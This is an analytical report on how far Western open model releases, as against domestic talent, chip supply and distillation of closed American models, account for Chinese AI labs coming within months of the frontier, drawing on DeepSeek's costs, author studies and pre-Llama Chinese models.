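# Would Chinese AI labs have reached the frontier without Western open releases?

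## The question and the terms it depends on

Chinese companies now build large language models close to the best American ones. A large language model is a computer program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that has learned from a huge body of text to write prose, answer questions and produce code. When the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026).

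People disagree about how much Western open releases helped Chinese AI companies. Since 2023 American and European firms, above all Meta with its Llama models, have published trained models, papers on how they trained them, and some of the software they used. In this report, an open release is the publication of any of these for anyone to use. Some observers think Chinese companies would have reached the same level anyway with Chinese engineers, published science and the chips China could get. Others think the releases mattered a great deal, because since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that training requires.

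The answer matters for whether Western developers should keep releasing their models openly. If the releases gave Chinese labs little, withholding future ones would sacrifice openness for no gain. That would be a real loss, since *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that open models already match closed ones on several economically valuable tasks at much lower prices. If the releases gave Chinese labs much, American firms have been giving away models trained on the chips that Washington won't let China buy. A forum post, *The Open-Weight Paradox*, makes this second point with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took about 3.8×10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and which anyone with an internet connection can download.

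In 2026 the US Commerce Department put export controls on Claude Fable 5, a decision it later reversed. According to Lawfare, this was the first time the department had controlled a model rather than the chips behind it. The day after the department imposed the controls, the Chinese developer Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download.

The frontier is the set of the most capable models publicly known at a given date. On the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023. Strictly speaking, then, Chinese labs have not reached the frontier, and the dispute is about how they came within months of it.

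### How developers make a model

A developer first chooses an architecture, which sets how many layers the network has, how wide they are, and how information passes between them. The network's weights, which are billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, start out random. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each step the network predicts the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that after trillions of tokens, the weights contain much of what the model has learned.

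Unlike training from scratch, fine-tuning starts with weights that already work and trains them further on a much smaller, more carefully chosen body of material. Developers also fine-tune their own models, first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards good output. This stage, called post-training, turns a predictor of text into a usable assistant.

The two stages need very different amounts of compute, the quantity of chip processing, which developers often count in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, published the bill for one model in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour:

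| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pretraining used more than 500 times as much chip time as post-training and occupied 2,048 chips for just under two months. Someone who starts from finished weights skips pretraining, the first row of the table, so free weights might make up for a shortage of chips. The ratio is specific to V3, though. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, use much more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's total also leaves out all the earlier research and trial runs, so it understates the full cost of developing the model.

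Compute also limits how large a model a developer can train. The South Korean team that built A.X K2 had 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days, estimated how many operations that allowed, and then chose a design to fit, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Chinese labs make the same calculation with far less compute than their American rivals have. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, based on figures in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

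### Weights, recipes and code

Anyone with a model's weights can run it, alter it and train it further without the developer's help. Published weights mainly save compute. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) argued that small, well-trained models let researchers without large clusters test new approaches and fine-tune for new tasks. But the recipient also takes on the model's size, architecture and whatever went into its training data. A lab that wants a substantially larger or stronger model still has to pretrain its own.

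A recipe is a published account of how a developer trained a model, including how it handled the data, which settings it used, the order of the stages, what failed and what fixed it. Other developers can use a recipe without repeating all the experiments behind it. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, points out that the secret version of such knowledge often amounts to a few sentences, and that researchers carry it between companies and countries when they change jobs. The public version can be just as short. For example, the A.X K2 team gave their model 64 attention heads (units that relate the words of a text to one another) partly because of what Moonshot's researchers had reported about their own model.

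Code is the software that carries out the training. Thousands of chips working on one model must constantly exchange results, and if the work is badly scheduled, chips sit idle while they wait. DeepSeek's engineers wrote a scheduling algorithm, DualPipe, that runs most of this communication at the same time as useful computation. A lab that can download software this good saves engineering time and therefore chip time.

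These distinctions matter when someone describes a Chinese model as "built on Llama", which can mean that a lab fine-tuned Meta's weights, or that it adopted Meta's published architecture and trained from scratch, paying for all the compute itself. Releases also mix the three ingredients in different proportions. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes openness as a gradient, with few developers sharing their training data and full training code. The first LLaMA was at the restricted end because Meta licensed it only for noncommercial research and approved applicants case by case. According to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (Yan, 2026), Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure, so that one release contained all three ingredients.

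Answers obtained from a closed model are something else. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on private servers and sell access. A competitor can buy that access, put millions of questions to the model and use the answers as training data for its own. This is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Toner cites Anthropic's report that three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million such interactions, in breach of its terms of service. She adds that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development but cannot copy a model whole. Nobody published anything in these cases. If Meta had never released Llama, this route would have stayed open, and if Meta releases nothing in future it will still be there. (Distilling a model whose weights are public is different,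 and counts as a use of an open release.)

### The main dates

- October 2022: the US Commerce Department announced, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), limits on China's access to advanced chips and to the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024.
- November 2022: OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Meinhardt and colleagues call the chip controls and ChatGPT "dual shocks" for Chinese developers.
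- February 2023: Meta released the first LLaMA, in four sizes up to 65 billion weights. Llama 2 followed in July, on terms that allowed most commercial use.
- December 2024: DeepSeek published V3, which it had trained on H800s, chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with the earlier US rules.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model. According to Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, it was the first to publicly match o1, OpenAI's model of that type.
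- July 2026: Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on the 17th and published its weights on the 27th.

The first LLaMA came out only four months after the chip controls, so Chinese labs spent almost no time under the controls before Llama was available, and they have never had Llama without the controls. There is therefore no clean period in which to study either effect separately.

### What "would they have got there?" asks

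The question is about what would have happened if Western developers had not made their open releases and everything else had stayed as similar as possible. It combines three questions that can have different answers.

The least informative version of the question is whether Chinese labs would ever have reached the frontier without Western open releases, because it sets no deadline. A person can answer yes and still believe that Llama saved China five years.

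The more useful question is how many months later Chinese labs would have reached the frontier. People usually discuss this in terms of the lag, which is the number of months between the first US model to reach a capability level and the first Chinese model to match it. OpenAI previewed o1 in September 2024 and released the full version that December. If R1 counts as the match, the lag was four months from the preview and about six weeks from the full release. Broader estimates also vary. Epoch AI measured an average lag of seven months since 2023. The UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for China's leading open models, according to NDTV. At Kimi K3's launch, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute put the lag at a "matter of weeks".

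The question is how much Western open releases helped Chinese labs, and the lag alone can understate that help because American researchers used Llama too. If Llama's absence had slowed Chinese labs by five months and American labs by two, the lag would have grown by only three months.

The answer also depends on how much money and time open releases save. Suppose a published recipe warns against a setting that ruins a training run, and a lab without the warning loses one full pretraining run of V3's size. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price, the lab loses about $5.3 million, a small sum for a large company. If the lab has only one cluster of 2,048 chips, it also loses nearly two months. The same release can therefore be worth little to Alibaba and a lot to a start-up. Most of the savings would also come from research and trial runs, which DeepSeek left out of its published total, so outsiders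 cannot see the savings.

All three answers depend on which Western releases we suppose never happened. Removing Meta's weights is a modest change, but removing every Western paper on training would be an enormous one, because V3 and its rivals use the Transformer, the architecture Google researchers published in 2017. American labs would also have lost those papers.

### Evidence about a world that did not happen

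Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 without Llama, so all the evidence is indirect. It consists of technical traces of Western releases in Chinese models, what the labs have disclosed, the timing of their progress, and the substitutes available at each date. Any of it can mislead. Two models may look alike because both teams read the same paper, and a company has reasons to understate how much it relied on others' work.

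Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that, around major US policy events, Chinese developers increased their copying of public code repositories for language models much more than American developers did. This is decent evidence that restrictions and interest in open material rise together. But copying a repository is very different from training a frontier model, and the comparison cannot show what those developers would have done with nothing to copy.

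Substitutes matter most for the size of the delay. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, works out the logic for a neighbouring problem, whether to withhold a model that attackers could misuse. Withholding delays only people who lack another route to something comparable: their own development, theft, leaks, distillation, access through intermediaries, a rival's release. The wait ends when the fastest route delivers. If each route *j* has a constant rate λⱼ of delivering per year, and the routes are independent, the average wait is

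1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …) years.

If two routes would each take two years on average, each has a rate of 0.5 per year. With both available, the average wait is one year, and adding a third route of the same kind cuts it to eight months. A release can therefore have been very useful to a lab and still have changed its arrival date only a little.

Commey's model assumes that the routes are independent, which is its weak point when applied to Llama. If Meta had kept its models private, some rivals might have felt less pressure to publish theirs, which would have slowed several routes at once. The model excludes such common shocks. It also treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, although a lab can get part of what it needs from a weaker model.

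### Four views

One view is that the releases made little difference because Chinese labs had the talent and resources to succeed without them. China's foreign ministry takes this view. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) quotes its spokesperson Mao Ning crediting "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". Mao was answering an American accusation, so the remark is weak evidence, but independent researchers have better arguments for the same position.

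Another view is that open releases substituted for scarce chips, so export controls made every free model and recipe more valuable. Jin and colleagues think restrictions may have made open, adaptable systems more valuable in this way, but they do not say that Chinese labs could not have managed without them.

Meinhardt and colleagues write that many Chinese labs first built on Llama and its architecture, but that China's best models soon stopped relying on American-trained ones. This is compatible with the idea that open releases substituted for chips, if they did so mostly in 2023 and 2024.

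The last view is that Chinese labs depended mainly on closed American models, through distillation. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency called distillation campaigns "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy, as CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reported. Dmitri Alperovitch, chairman of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, makes the milder claim, quoted in Just Security, that such theft explains part of China's rapid progress. Toner, who testified five months before the agencies' advisory, thought distillation was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary factor. If the agencies are right, a ban on publishing weights would not affect the main way Chinese labs benefit from American models.

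## The view that open releases made little difference

People who hold this view think Chinese labs already had what they needed. China's universities and companies employed plenty of good AI researchers, who could read the important ideas in public papers, and the labs had enough chips to train large models. The leading labs trained their models from scratch, so they did not need Meta's weights for the expensive part. On this view, Chinese developers would have been slightly inconvenienced without Llama but would have reached today's level at about the same time.

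Some people who argue that Chinese labs didn't need Llama also believe that those labs needed Western papers and code, and the two views are compatible.

### Who makes the argument

China's foreign ministry comes closest to claiming that China developed its AI alone, though in the official transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026* (2026), Mao credits a "commitment to open cooperation" in the same sentence as self-reliance. Mao was answering an accusation of distillation from American agencies. Chan reports that the agencies dated the distillation to "at least late 2024", which leaves open how Chinese labs made their earlier models.

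In 2025, an anonymous Chinese engineer wrote a rebuttal to an essay about DeepSeek and export controls by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* translates the rebuttal, which circulated widely among Chinese AI professionals. The engineer argues that by 2024 or 2025 any team with enough money and engineering skill could have reached DeepSeek's level, and that DeepSeek got there first. The engineer also argues that even with no access to OpenAI's data, DeepSeek could have built R1-Zero, a version of its reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning without first studying example answers.

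The engineer's reason is that AI progress rests on open research papers, open codebases and shared engineering practice. That is a good answer to the claim that DeepSeek depended on OpenAI's private data. But it supports the view that open releases mattered, since free training code and papers that describe training methods are open releases. The dispute is also mostly about delay, and the engineer concedes that export controls may delay some Chinese breakthroughs in the short term.

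Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a related claim in August 2026, when he defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" (Fortune, 2026). If competitors will learn from a model however its owner distributes it, publishing the weights gives away less than it seems to. Zuckerberg has an interest in that conclusion, and critics told Fortune that his message was self-serving. A year earlier, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he had become more cautious and expected Meta to be choosier about what it open-sourced. He cited the risk from superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability.

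### The researchers

The premise about talent has the best evidence of the four. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) studied everyone credited on the five main papers that DeepSeek published from January 2024 to early 2025. They reconstructed each person's career from the institutions listed in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published their update, which added the papers on DeepSeek's V3.2 and V4 models.

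| | April 2025 study | June 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors and contributors | 223 | 356 |
| With known institutions | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at a US institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per person | 249 | 681 |

More than half of these DeepSeek authors never studied or worked outside China, as far as the records show. Of the 49 with American ties in the first study, 31 had spent only one year there. The median DeepSeek author also had a research record comparable to that of the authors credited on OpenAI's o1, with an h-index of 7 (seven papers with at least seven citations each) against 6. Citations rose between the two studies partly because DeepSeek's own 2025 papers attracted attention.

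The records have errors, though. Zegart and Johnston list Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, among the researchers who moved back and forth between the United States and China. But his background is entirely local, according to a July 2024 interview that the newsletter ChinaTalk translated in *Deepseek*. The employers in the study also include Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a company called FuelCell Energy, which are unlikely to employ language-model engineers. The catalogue has probably merged some DeepSeek authors with other people of the same name. Such mistakes mostly add foreign ties, so the true share of homegrown researchers is probably higher than 55%. They may also inflate the DeepSeek authors' citation counts, which would weaken the comparison with OpenAI.

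There are other reasons for caution. DeepSeek credits many people who do no research. Of the 197 people named on the V3 paper, 30 annotated data and 17 worked in business and compliance. The most important contributors also had more foreign experience than the rest. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. The 80 people with American ties were the most cited group in the 2026 study, averaging 4,108 citations each.

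DeepSeek may also be unusual, because it had a hedge fund to pay its bills and was under no pressure to sell anything. Kevin Xu, an investor who used to work at GitHub, warned in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* that people should pause before drawing wider conclusions from the company.

Publication counts cover the whole country. In 2024 Chinese researchers produced 17.8% of the world's AI publications and the United States 7.3%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's institute for AI. China also received 20.6% of the citations, against 12.6%. Raw counts can reward quantity, so the survey's list of the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year is more useful:

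| Year | With US authors | With Chinese authors |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 33 |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 |
| 2024 | 46 | 41 |

China already had a third of the top 100 AI publications in 2021, two years before the first LLaMA, so Meta's releases can't explain its research strength. The publication data cover only English-language work, and in 2024 the compilers couldn't determine a country for 39% of publications. The data also describe a different group from the people who train models. Universities wrote 68% of AI publications in 2024, while companies built more than 90% of notable models in 2025. A country can lead in publications without leading in models. Stanford HAI counted 59 notable models from American developers in 2025 and 35 from Chinese developers.

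Liang didn't think talent had been enough. He told his interviewer that when ChatGPT appeared, Chinese investors and large technology companies thought the gap was too big and decided to concentrate on applications. He thought China lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people. DeepSeek hired mostly new graduates, doctoral students near the end of their studies and people a few years out of university, a habit it inherited from High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund. 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) reports that the fund attributed its growth to choosing inexperienced people with potential.

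Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese companies that make competitive models, including the phone maker Xiaomi and the food-delivery company Meituan. That breadth fits the view that China had deep reserves of talent. The same breadth would be expected if Western and Chinese developers had published so much that any well-funded company could follow their methods, so it does little to settle the question.

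### Large models before Llama

Chinese groups were training very large models well before Meta released the first LLaMA in February 2023. The model to match was OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. OpenAI described it in a 2020 paper but kept the weights private and sold access to the model. As of 2021, no Western developer had published the weights of a language model that large, so this period is the closest historical comparison to a world without Llama.

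*PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, April 2021) describes a Chinese-language model with 207 billion weights, trained on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips, the same number of chips DeepSeek later used for V3. The weights alone took up about 750 gigabytes, and a single chip could hold only 30 to 40, so the team had to split the model across chips. They divided its 64 layers into 16 groups of four, gave each group its own set of chips, and split the arithmetic inside each layer across that set. Huawei's training software, MindSpore, handled the communication between the pieces. Splitting a model like this is among the harder engineering problems in the field, and a Chinese team solved it with Chinese chips and software.

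Two months later the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence launched Wu Dao 2.0 with 1.75 trillion weights, ten times as many as GPT-3. In *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI*, Du (2021) reported that the academy called it "the world's largest ever". According to Engadget's *China's gigantic multi-modal AI is no one-trick pony*, it came out only three months after version 1.0, and the academy's software could train it on both supercomputers and conventional GPUs.

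Wu Dao was less powerful than its number of weights suggests because it was a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. DeepSeek's V2, for example, uses 21 billion of its 236 billion weights for any one token. Analytics India Magazine reported that Wu Dao 2.0 had surpassed the previous best results on nine benchmark tasks, including one in image recognition. According to an account from Tsinghua University, the academy claimed that one of the Wu Dao models wrote poetry at close to human level. Both results are little evidence of how Wu Dao would have compared with GPT-3 in ordinary use.

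Critics say that the size of these early models was no guide to their quality, and the developers' own figures support them. Zeng and colleagues measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. Their largest model scored 15.59 and the 13-billion-weight version 17.69, so about sixteen times as many weights reduced perplexity by only 12%. The models were still improving when training stopped, and the team described them as "still under-trained". They ran few-shot tests, in which a model has to do a task after seeing a handful of examples, only on the two smaller versions. The paper therefore has no few-shot result for the largest model to compare with those that made GPT-3 well known.

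One likely cause is a shortage of text. The largest PanGu-α model was trained on a dataset of about 260 billion tokens, some of them used more than once. That is a little over one token of distinct text per weight, compared with about 22 for DeepSeek's V3.

Baidu, the search company, published the next of these models in December 2021. *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (2021) compares Chinese models on sorting news articles by topic. PanGu-α scored 60.26% with 13 billion weights, slightly below its version with 2.6 billion. On a variant of the same test, Yuan 1.0 scored 57.47% with 13 billion weights and 57.19% with 245 billion, so the larger version of each model did slightly worse. Baidu's Titan scored 72.60% on the first test, 12 points above the larger PanGu-α. Chinese developers made this progress in eight months without help from Llama.

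The last of the large models before Llama came from Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) in October 2022, the month Washington announced its chip controls. *GLM-130B* (2022) reports the model's results on 112 language tasks and includes an appendix of lessons about training models with 100 billion weights or more, including what went wrong. A Chinese group had published an open recipe four months before the first LLaMA, and Zhipu's later models therefore grew out of pretraining experience it already had.

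So the people who say Chinese labs could train large models without Meta are right. It is less clear that those labs could have kept close to the frontier. A Chinese model that equalled GPT-3 in October 2022 would still have been more than two years late, whereas Epoch AI puts the average lag since 2023 at seven months. Llama may not explain the faster pace, because ChatGPT also persuaded Chinese companies to spend far more on language models, and that alone might account for it. But the record from 2021 and 2022 doesn't show Chinese labs catching up by themselves, and Liang's recollection of how far behind people felt when ChatGPT appeared suggests that they weren't catching up.

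The same record only partly supports the premise about chips, because Chinese groups trained these models before the controls took effect. DeepSeek also started early. By Xu's account it had run its own data centre since about 2019, and according to the 2024 interview, High-Flyer had 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, the only reserve of that size outside the big technology companies. Gul reports that Meituan trained LongCat 2.0, released in June 2026, without any Nvidia hardware. However, Liang named the bans on advanced chips as DeepSeek's real problem in 2024, and he told investors in 2026 that the company could "acquire some noncompliant chips", according to leaked minutes described in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*.

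### Public papers and open tools

Chinese researchers owed part of their productivity to Western material that anyone could use. PanGu-α is a good test of this objection because its developers relied on Chinese chips and software more than almost anyone else at the time. They still used the Transformer architecture from Google's researchers and a GPT-style design inspired by GPT-3. They also copied the GPT-3 paper's method for filtering out poor documents, which was to train a small classifier to score each document and discard those below a threshold. They caught spam with fastText, a free library, and cleaned their text with Spark and Hadoop, two free systems for processing large amounts of data. About 65% of that text came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.

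Wu Dao's developers wrote their own training software, FastMoE, because they wanted to train a mixture-of-experts model at a scale that only Google had reached. But they built it on PyTorch, the free framework that Facebook (now Meta) created, and made it easy to combine with Megatron-LM, Nvidia's published code for training very large models. Xu says that for years engineers across the Chinese industry used mostly Western open-source software to do their jobs and help their companies catch up. Around 2018, he says, many of them began to want to publish software of their own.

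This objection defeats any claim that China reached the frontier alone, but it has less effect on the case about Llama. The borrowed items above all predate Llama, and American companies used most of them too, so losing them would have slowed both countries. Some of the tools also had substitutes. Huawei had a working alternative to PyTorch by 2021, although building it must have cost a great deal, and a start-up couldn't have done the same.

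Published training methods are harder to dismiss. Anyone who says that "the key ideas were in public papers" is assuming that those papers would have been published anyway. But from 2023 onwards, many of the papers and much of the code came out together with open models, so part of that literature would have been missing without the releases. An argument that Chinese labs needed only the literature therefore has to specify which literature, and the engineer who answered Amodei does not specify it.

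Liang acknowledged that for thirty years Chinese companies had waited for better hardware and software as if they fell from the sky, when generations of "Western-led tech communities" had worked to produce them. He wanted China to become a contributor "instead of freeriding". He also doubted that secrecy could preserve a technical lead, and pointed out that OpenAI's closed approach hadn't stopped others from catching up.

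### Why DeepSeek did not copy Llama

The remaining premise is that the leading labs trained their own models, and DeepSeek is the usual example. In the July 2024 interview, the reporter told Liang that most Chinese companies directly copied the current Llama architecture and built applications on it, and asked why DeepSeek had started with the model's structure instead. Liang didn't dispute this description of his rivals, and said that using Llama's structure was reasonable for a company that wanted to launch products quickly.

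He gave two reasons for doing otherwise. DeepSeek's goal was artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human abilities, and he thought reaching it with limited resources would require new model structures. He also thought Llama's structure was out of date, and estimated that it was two generations behind the best international work in training efficiency and running cost.

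The second reason supports the view that open releases made little difference. If the model structure that Meta published was already two generations old, copying it could save a company time but couldn't get it to the frontier. The companies that got closest would be the ones that designed something better, and they would have had to do that with or without Llama. Llama may even have held some Chinese companies back, because it was so easy to build on that they put off learning to design their own models. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it fits Liang's complaint that Chinese firms were used to following.

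DeepSeek's V2, released in May 2024, is an example of what he had in mind. As a language model writes, it stores information about every earlier token in a key-value cache, so that it can relate the next word to what came before. The cache grows with the text and takes up expensive memory. A young DeepSeek researcher thought of compressing it, and a team spent months making the idea work. The resulting method, multi-head latent attention, shrank the cache by 93% compared with DeepSeek's previous large model. V2 also cost 42.5% less to train than that model. According to the introduction to the interview, running V2 cost about a seventh as much as running Meta's Llama 3 70B.

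DeepSeek pretrained V2 on 8.1 trillion tokens it had collected itself, so Meta's weights saved it none of that work. Liang added that nobody on the V2 team had come back from overseas. His account may be a little too tidy. Xu noticed that Liang's rare interviews always include a recruiting pitch, and a story about inventive young local researchers helps with recruiting. DeepSeek also learned to train models on a conventional design before replacing it. The abstract of its first language-model paper, from January 2024, describes models of 7 billion and 67 billion weights in "commonly used open-source configurations". The larger model's main point of comparison was Llama 2 70B, which it beat in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

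Liang also admitted that Chinese labs were still much less efficient than the best foreign ones. He estimated that China's best models might need twice the computing power to get the same result because of weaker model structures and training methods, and twice as much again because they learned less from the same amount of data, for a total of four times as much. These are one founder's rough guesses, but he was well placed to know and had little reason to exaggerate his own country's weakness.

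Suppose a leading foreign lab could train some model on 2,048 chips in two months. With Liang's fourfold handicap, a Chinese lab would need eight months with the same chips, or 8,192 chips to finish in two. He made the estimate almost a year and a half after the first LLaMA came out, so Meta's releases hadn't closed the gap by then, as one would expect if Llama mattered little at the frontier. Liang said in the same interview that there are no secrets in technology, "but replication requires time and cost". A published method that removed either half of the handicap would have helped a Chinese lab as much as doubling its supply of chips, which it couldn't easily do by buying more.

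## The view that open releases stood in for scarce chips

This view starts from the kind of handicap Liang described. If Chinese labs needed several times the computing power of their foreign rivals, and US law limited the chips they could buy, anything that saved chip time was very useful to them. Finished weights save the most, because another company has already done the training. People who hold this view think Meta and other Western developers gave Chinese labs the results of training runs they lacked the chips to do themselves.

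The argument has five steps:

1. Building a more capable model takes more compute.
2. US export controls limit how much compute Chinese labs can get.
3. Weights are the product of compute that someone has already spent, so a lab that downloads them gets the result without the chips.
4. Chinese labs used Western weights.
5. Nothing else they could get would have served them as well.

Few people dispute that capable models take a lot of compute to train. The US Commerce Department relied on this in January 2025, when it restricted exports of the weights of closed models. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary of the rule, officials treated training compute as a reasonable proxy for a model's performance and set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. They did not restrict open weights. Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained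 with about 3.8×10²⁵ operations, would have been below the threshold even if Meta had kept it closed.

The controls affect the quality of chips as well as their number. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) compares the H800, the chip that DeepSeek used, with Nvidia's standard H100. To comply, Nvidia cut the speed at which H800s in the same server exchange data from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. How much such limits hurt a lab depended on the chips it already had.

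RAND, an American research institute, calls weights an AI company's "crown jewels" in a report on protecting them from thieves, because they come from large investments in data, algorithms and compute. When a developer publishes its weights, anyone can benefit from the compute already used to train them without having to steal them.

The last two steps are the weakest. Meinhardt and colleagues describe early Chinese models as built on Llama "and its architecture", but these models support the fourth step only where labs started from Meta's weights. A lab that copied just the architecture still needed the chips for pretraining, so such copying shows only that Meta's designs were useful.

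The claim that nothing else would have worked as well as open releases is harder still to establish, because it requires knowing what each lab would have done without them. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, gives a reason for doubt when he attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in its reinforcement learning, not to copying American competitors.

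### Who makes the argument

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department that runs the chip controls, gave the fullest official statement of this view. In July 2024, NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* warned that rival countries with access to open weights "would not need to make the same investments in semiconductors and other hardware" to get similarly strong models. The agency also expected companies in those countries to put what they saved on training into products and marketing.

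NTIA's evidence was thin. It supported the sentence about semiconductors with a New York Times article on China's dependence on American technology. It also cited a comment from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that leading Chinese labs had used Llama's "architecture and training process" to train their own models, though those labs still needed chips to do so. NTIA concluded that how much American open models help such countries develop AI "is unknown".

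Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook (now Meta), made a much more confident claim in written testimony to a Senate hearing. She wrote that Llama "has contributed significantly to Chinese advances in AI technologies like DeepSeek". The hearing took place on 9 April 2025 (Roll Call, *Whistleblower*, 2025), less than three months after DeepSeek released R1.

Her testimony is weak evidence on this point. She worked at the company for nearly seven years from 2011, so she left about five years before the first LLaMA came out, and her written statement contains no evidence for the claim about DeepSeek. She also drew a "straight line" from Meta's briefings of Chinese officials, which she says began as early as 2015, to Chinese military models that rely on Llama, but downloading Llama did not require a briefing. She was in a good position to describe how Meta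 behaved towards Beijing in the 2010s, which was the main subject of her testimony.

*Sustaining U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank American Action Forum, described open-source models as "the loophole that allowed DeepSeek to circumvent U.S. export controls on advanced chips", although the Forum thought that closing the loophole would be a mistake. The Forum incorrectly said that DeepSeek used Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama to enable R1's reasoning. DeepSeek trained R1 first, then used R1's answers to train smaller models that started from Qwen and Llama weights. R1's reasoning did not come from these Chinese and Western open releases, although the smaller models depended on them.

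Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* also disagrees with the Forum's account. It says that DeepSeek did not build on another open model but used OpenAI's o1 "for inspiration and training". If so, the gap in the controls was access to a closed model.

The most careful version of the argument is about future releases. *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?*, published in November 2024 by the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, argued that each large increase in model size takes about two years because companies have to design, make and connect a new generation of chips. The Foundation expected the controls to constrain China more with each generation, as Nvidia's unrestricted chips pulled further ahead of those China could buy. If Meta then published a model from the new generation, China could "leap-frog to the state of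 the art overnight". But the Foundation was not very worried about the Llama models available at the time, because it thought China had already largely caught up with the GPT-4 generation.

### Why scarcity makes a free model worth more

A lab that can rent unlimited chips at $2 an hour saves $2 for every GPU-hour that a free model spares it. When a lab can't get more chips, every hour it spends on one project has to come from another, so a saved hour is worth whatever the lab gains by using it on the best project it previously had no room for. Economists call this value the shadow price.

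Suppose a lab is short of chips and has a backlog of experiments that it values at $10 per GPU-hour. If a free model spares it a training run of V3's size, about 2.8 million GPU-hours, and the backlog is large enough to fill that time, the release is worth $28 million to the lab. A lab that could rent unlimited chips would save only the $5.6 million cost of the run, so the restriction on chips makes the same release worth five times as much.

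The effect can be large even at ordinary prices. Chinese companies rarely disclose what they spend on compute, but MiniMax and Z.ai had to when they listed in Hong Kong. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses those disclosures to put MiniMax's research compute at $141 million in the year to September 2025. At $2 per GPU-hour, repeating Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $62 million, or 44% of that budget.

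In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) describe China's support for open weights as a deliberate response to its shortage of compute, which leading Chinese AI founders say leaves the country about two years behind. When Chinese labs publish their weights, other Chinese labs don't have to repeat the training. This supports the view that open releases can make up for scarce chips, but it weakens the claim that Chinese labs needed Meta, because the releases can come from China.

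Epoch AI points out that a shortage of compute also pushes labs towards risky ideas that could save a lot of it, while a richer lab has more to lose if an unusual design fails in a huge run. Each idea that succeeds reduces the compute a lab can save by using a free model.

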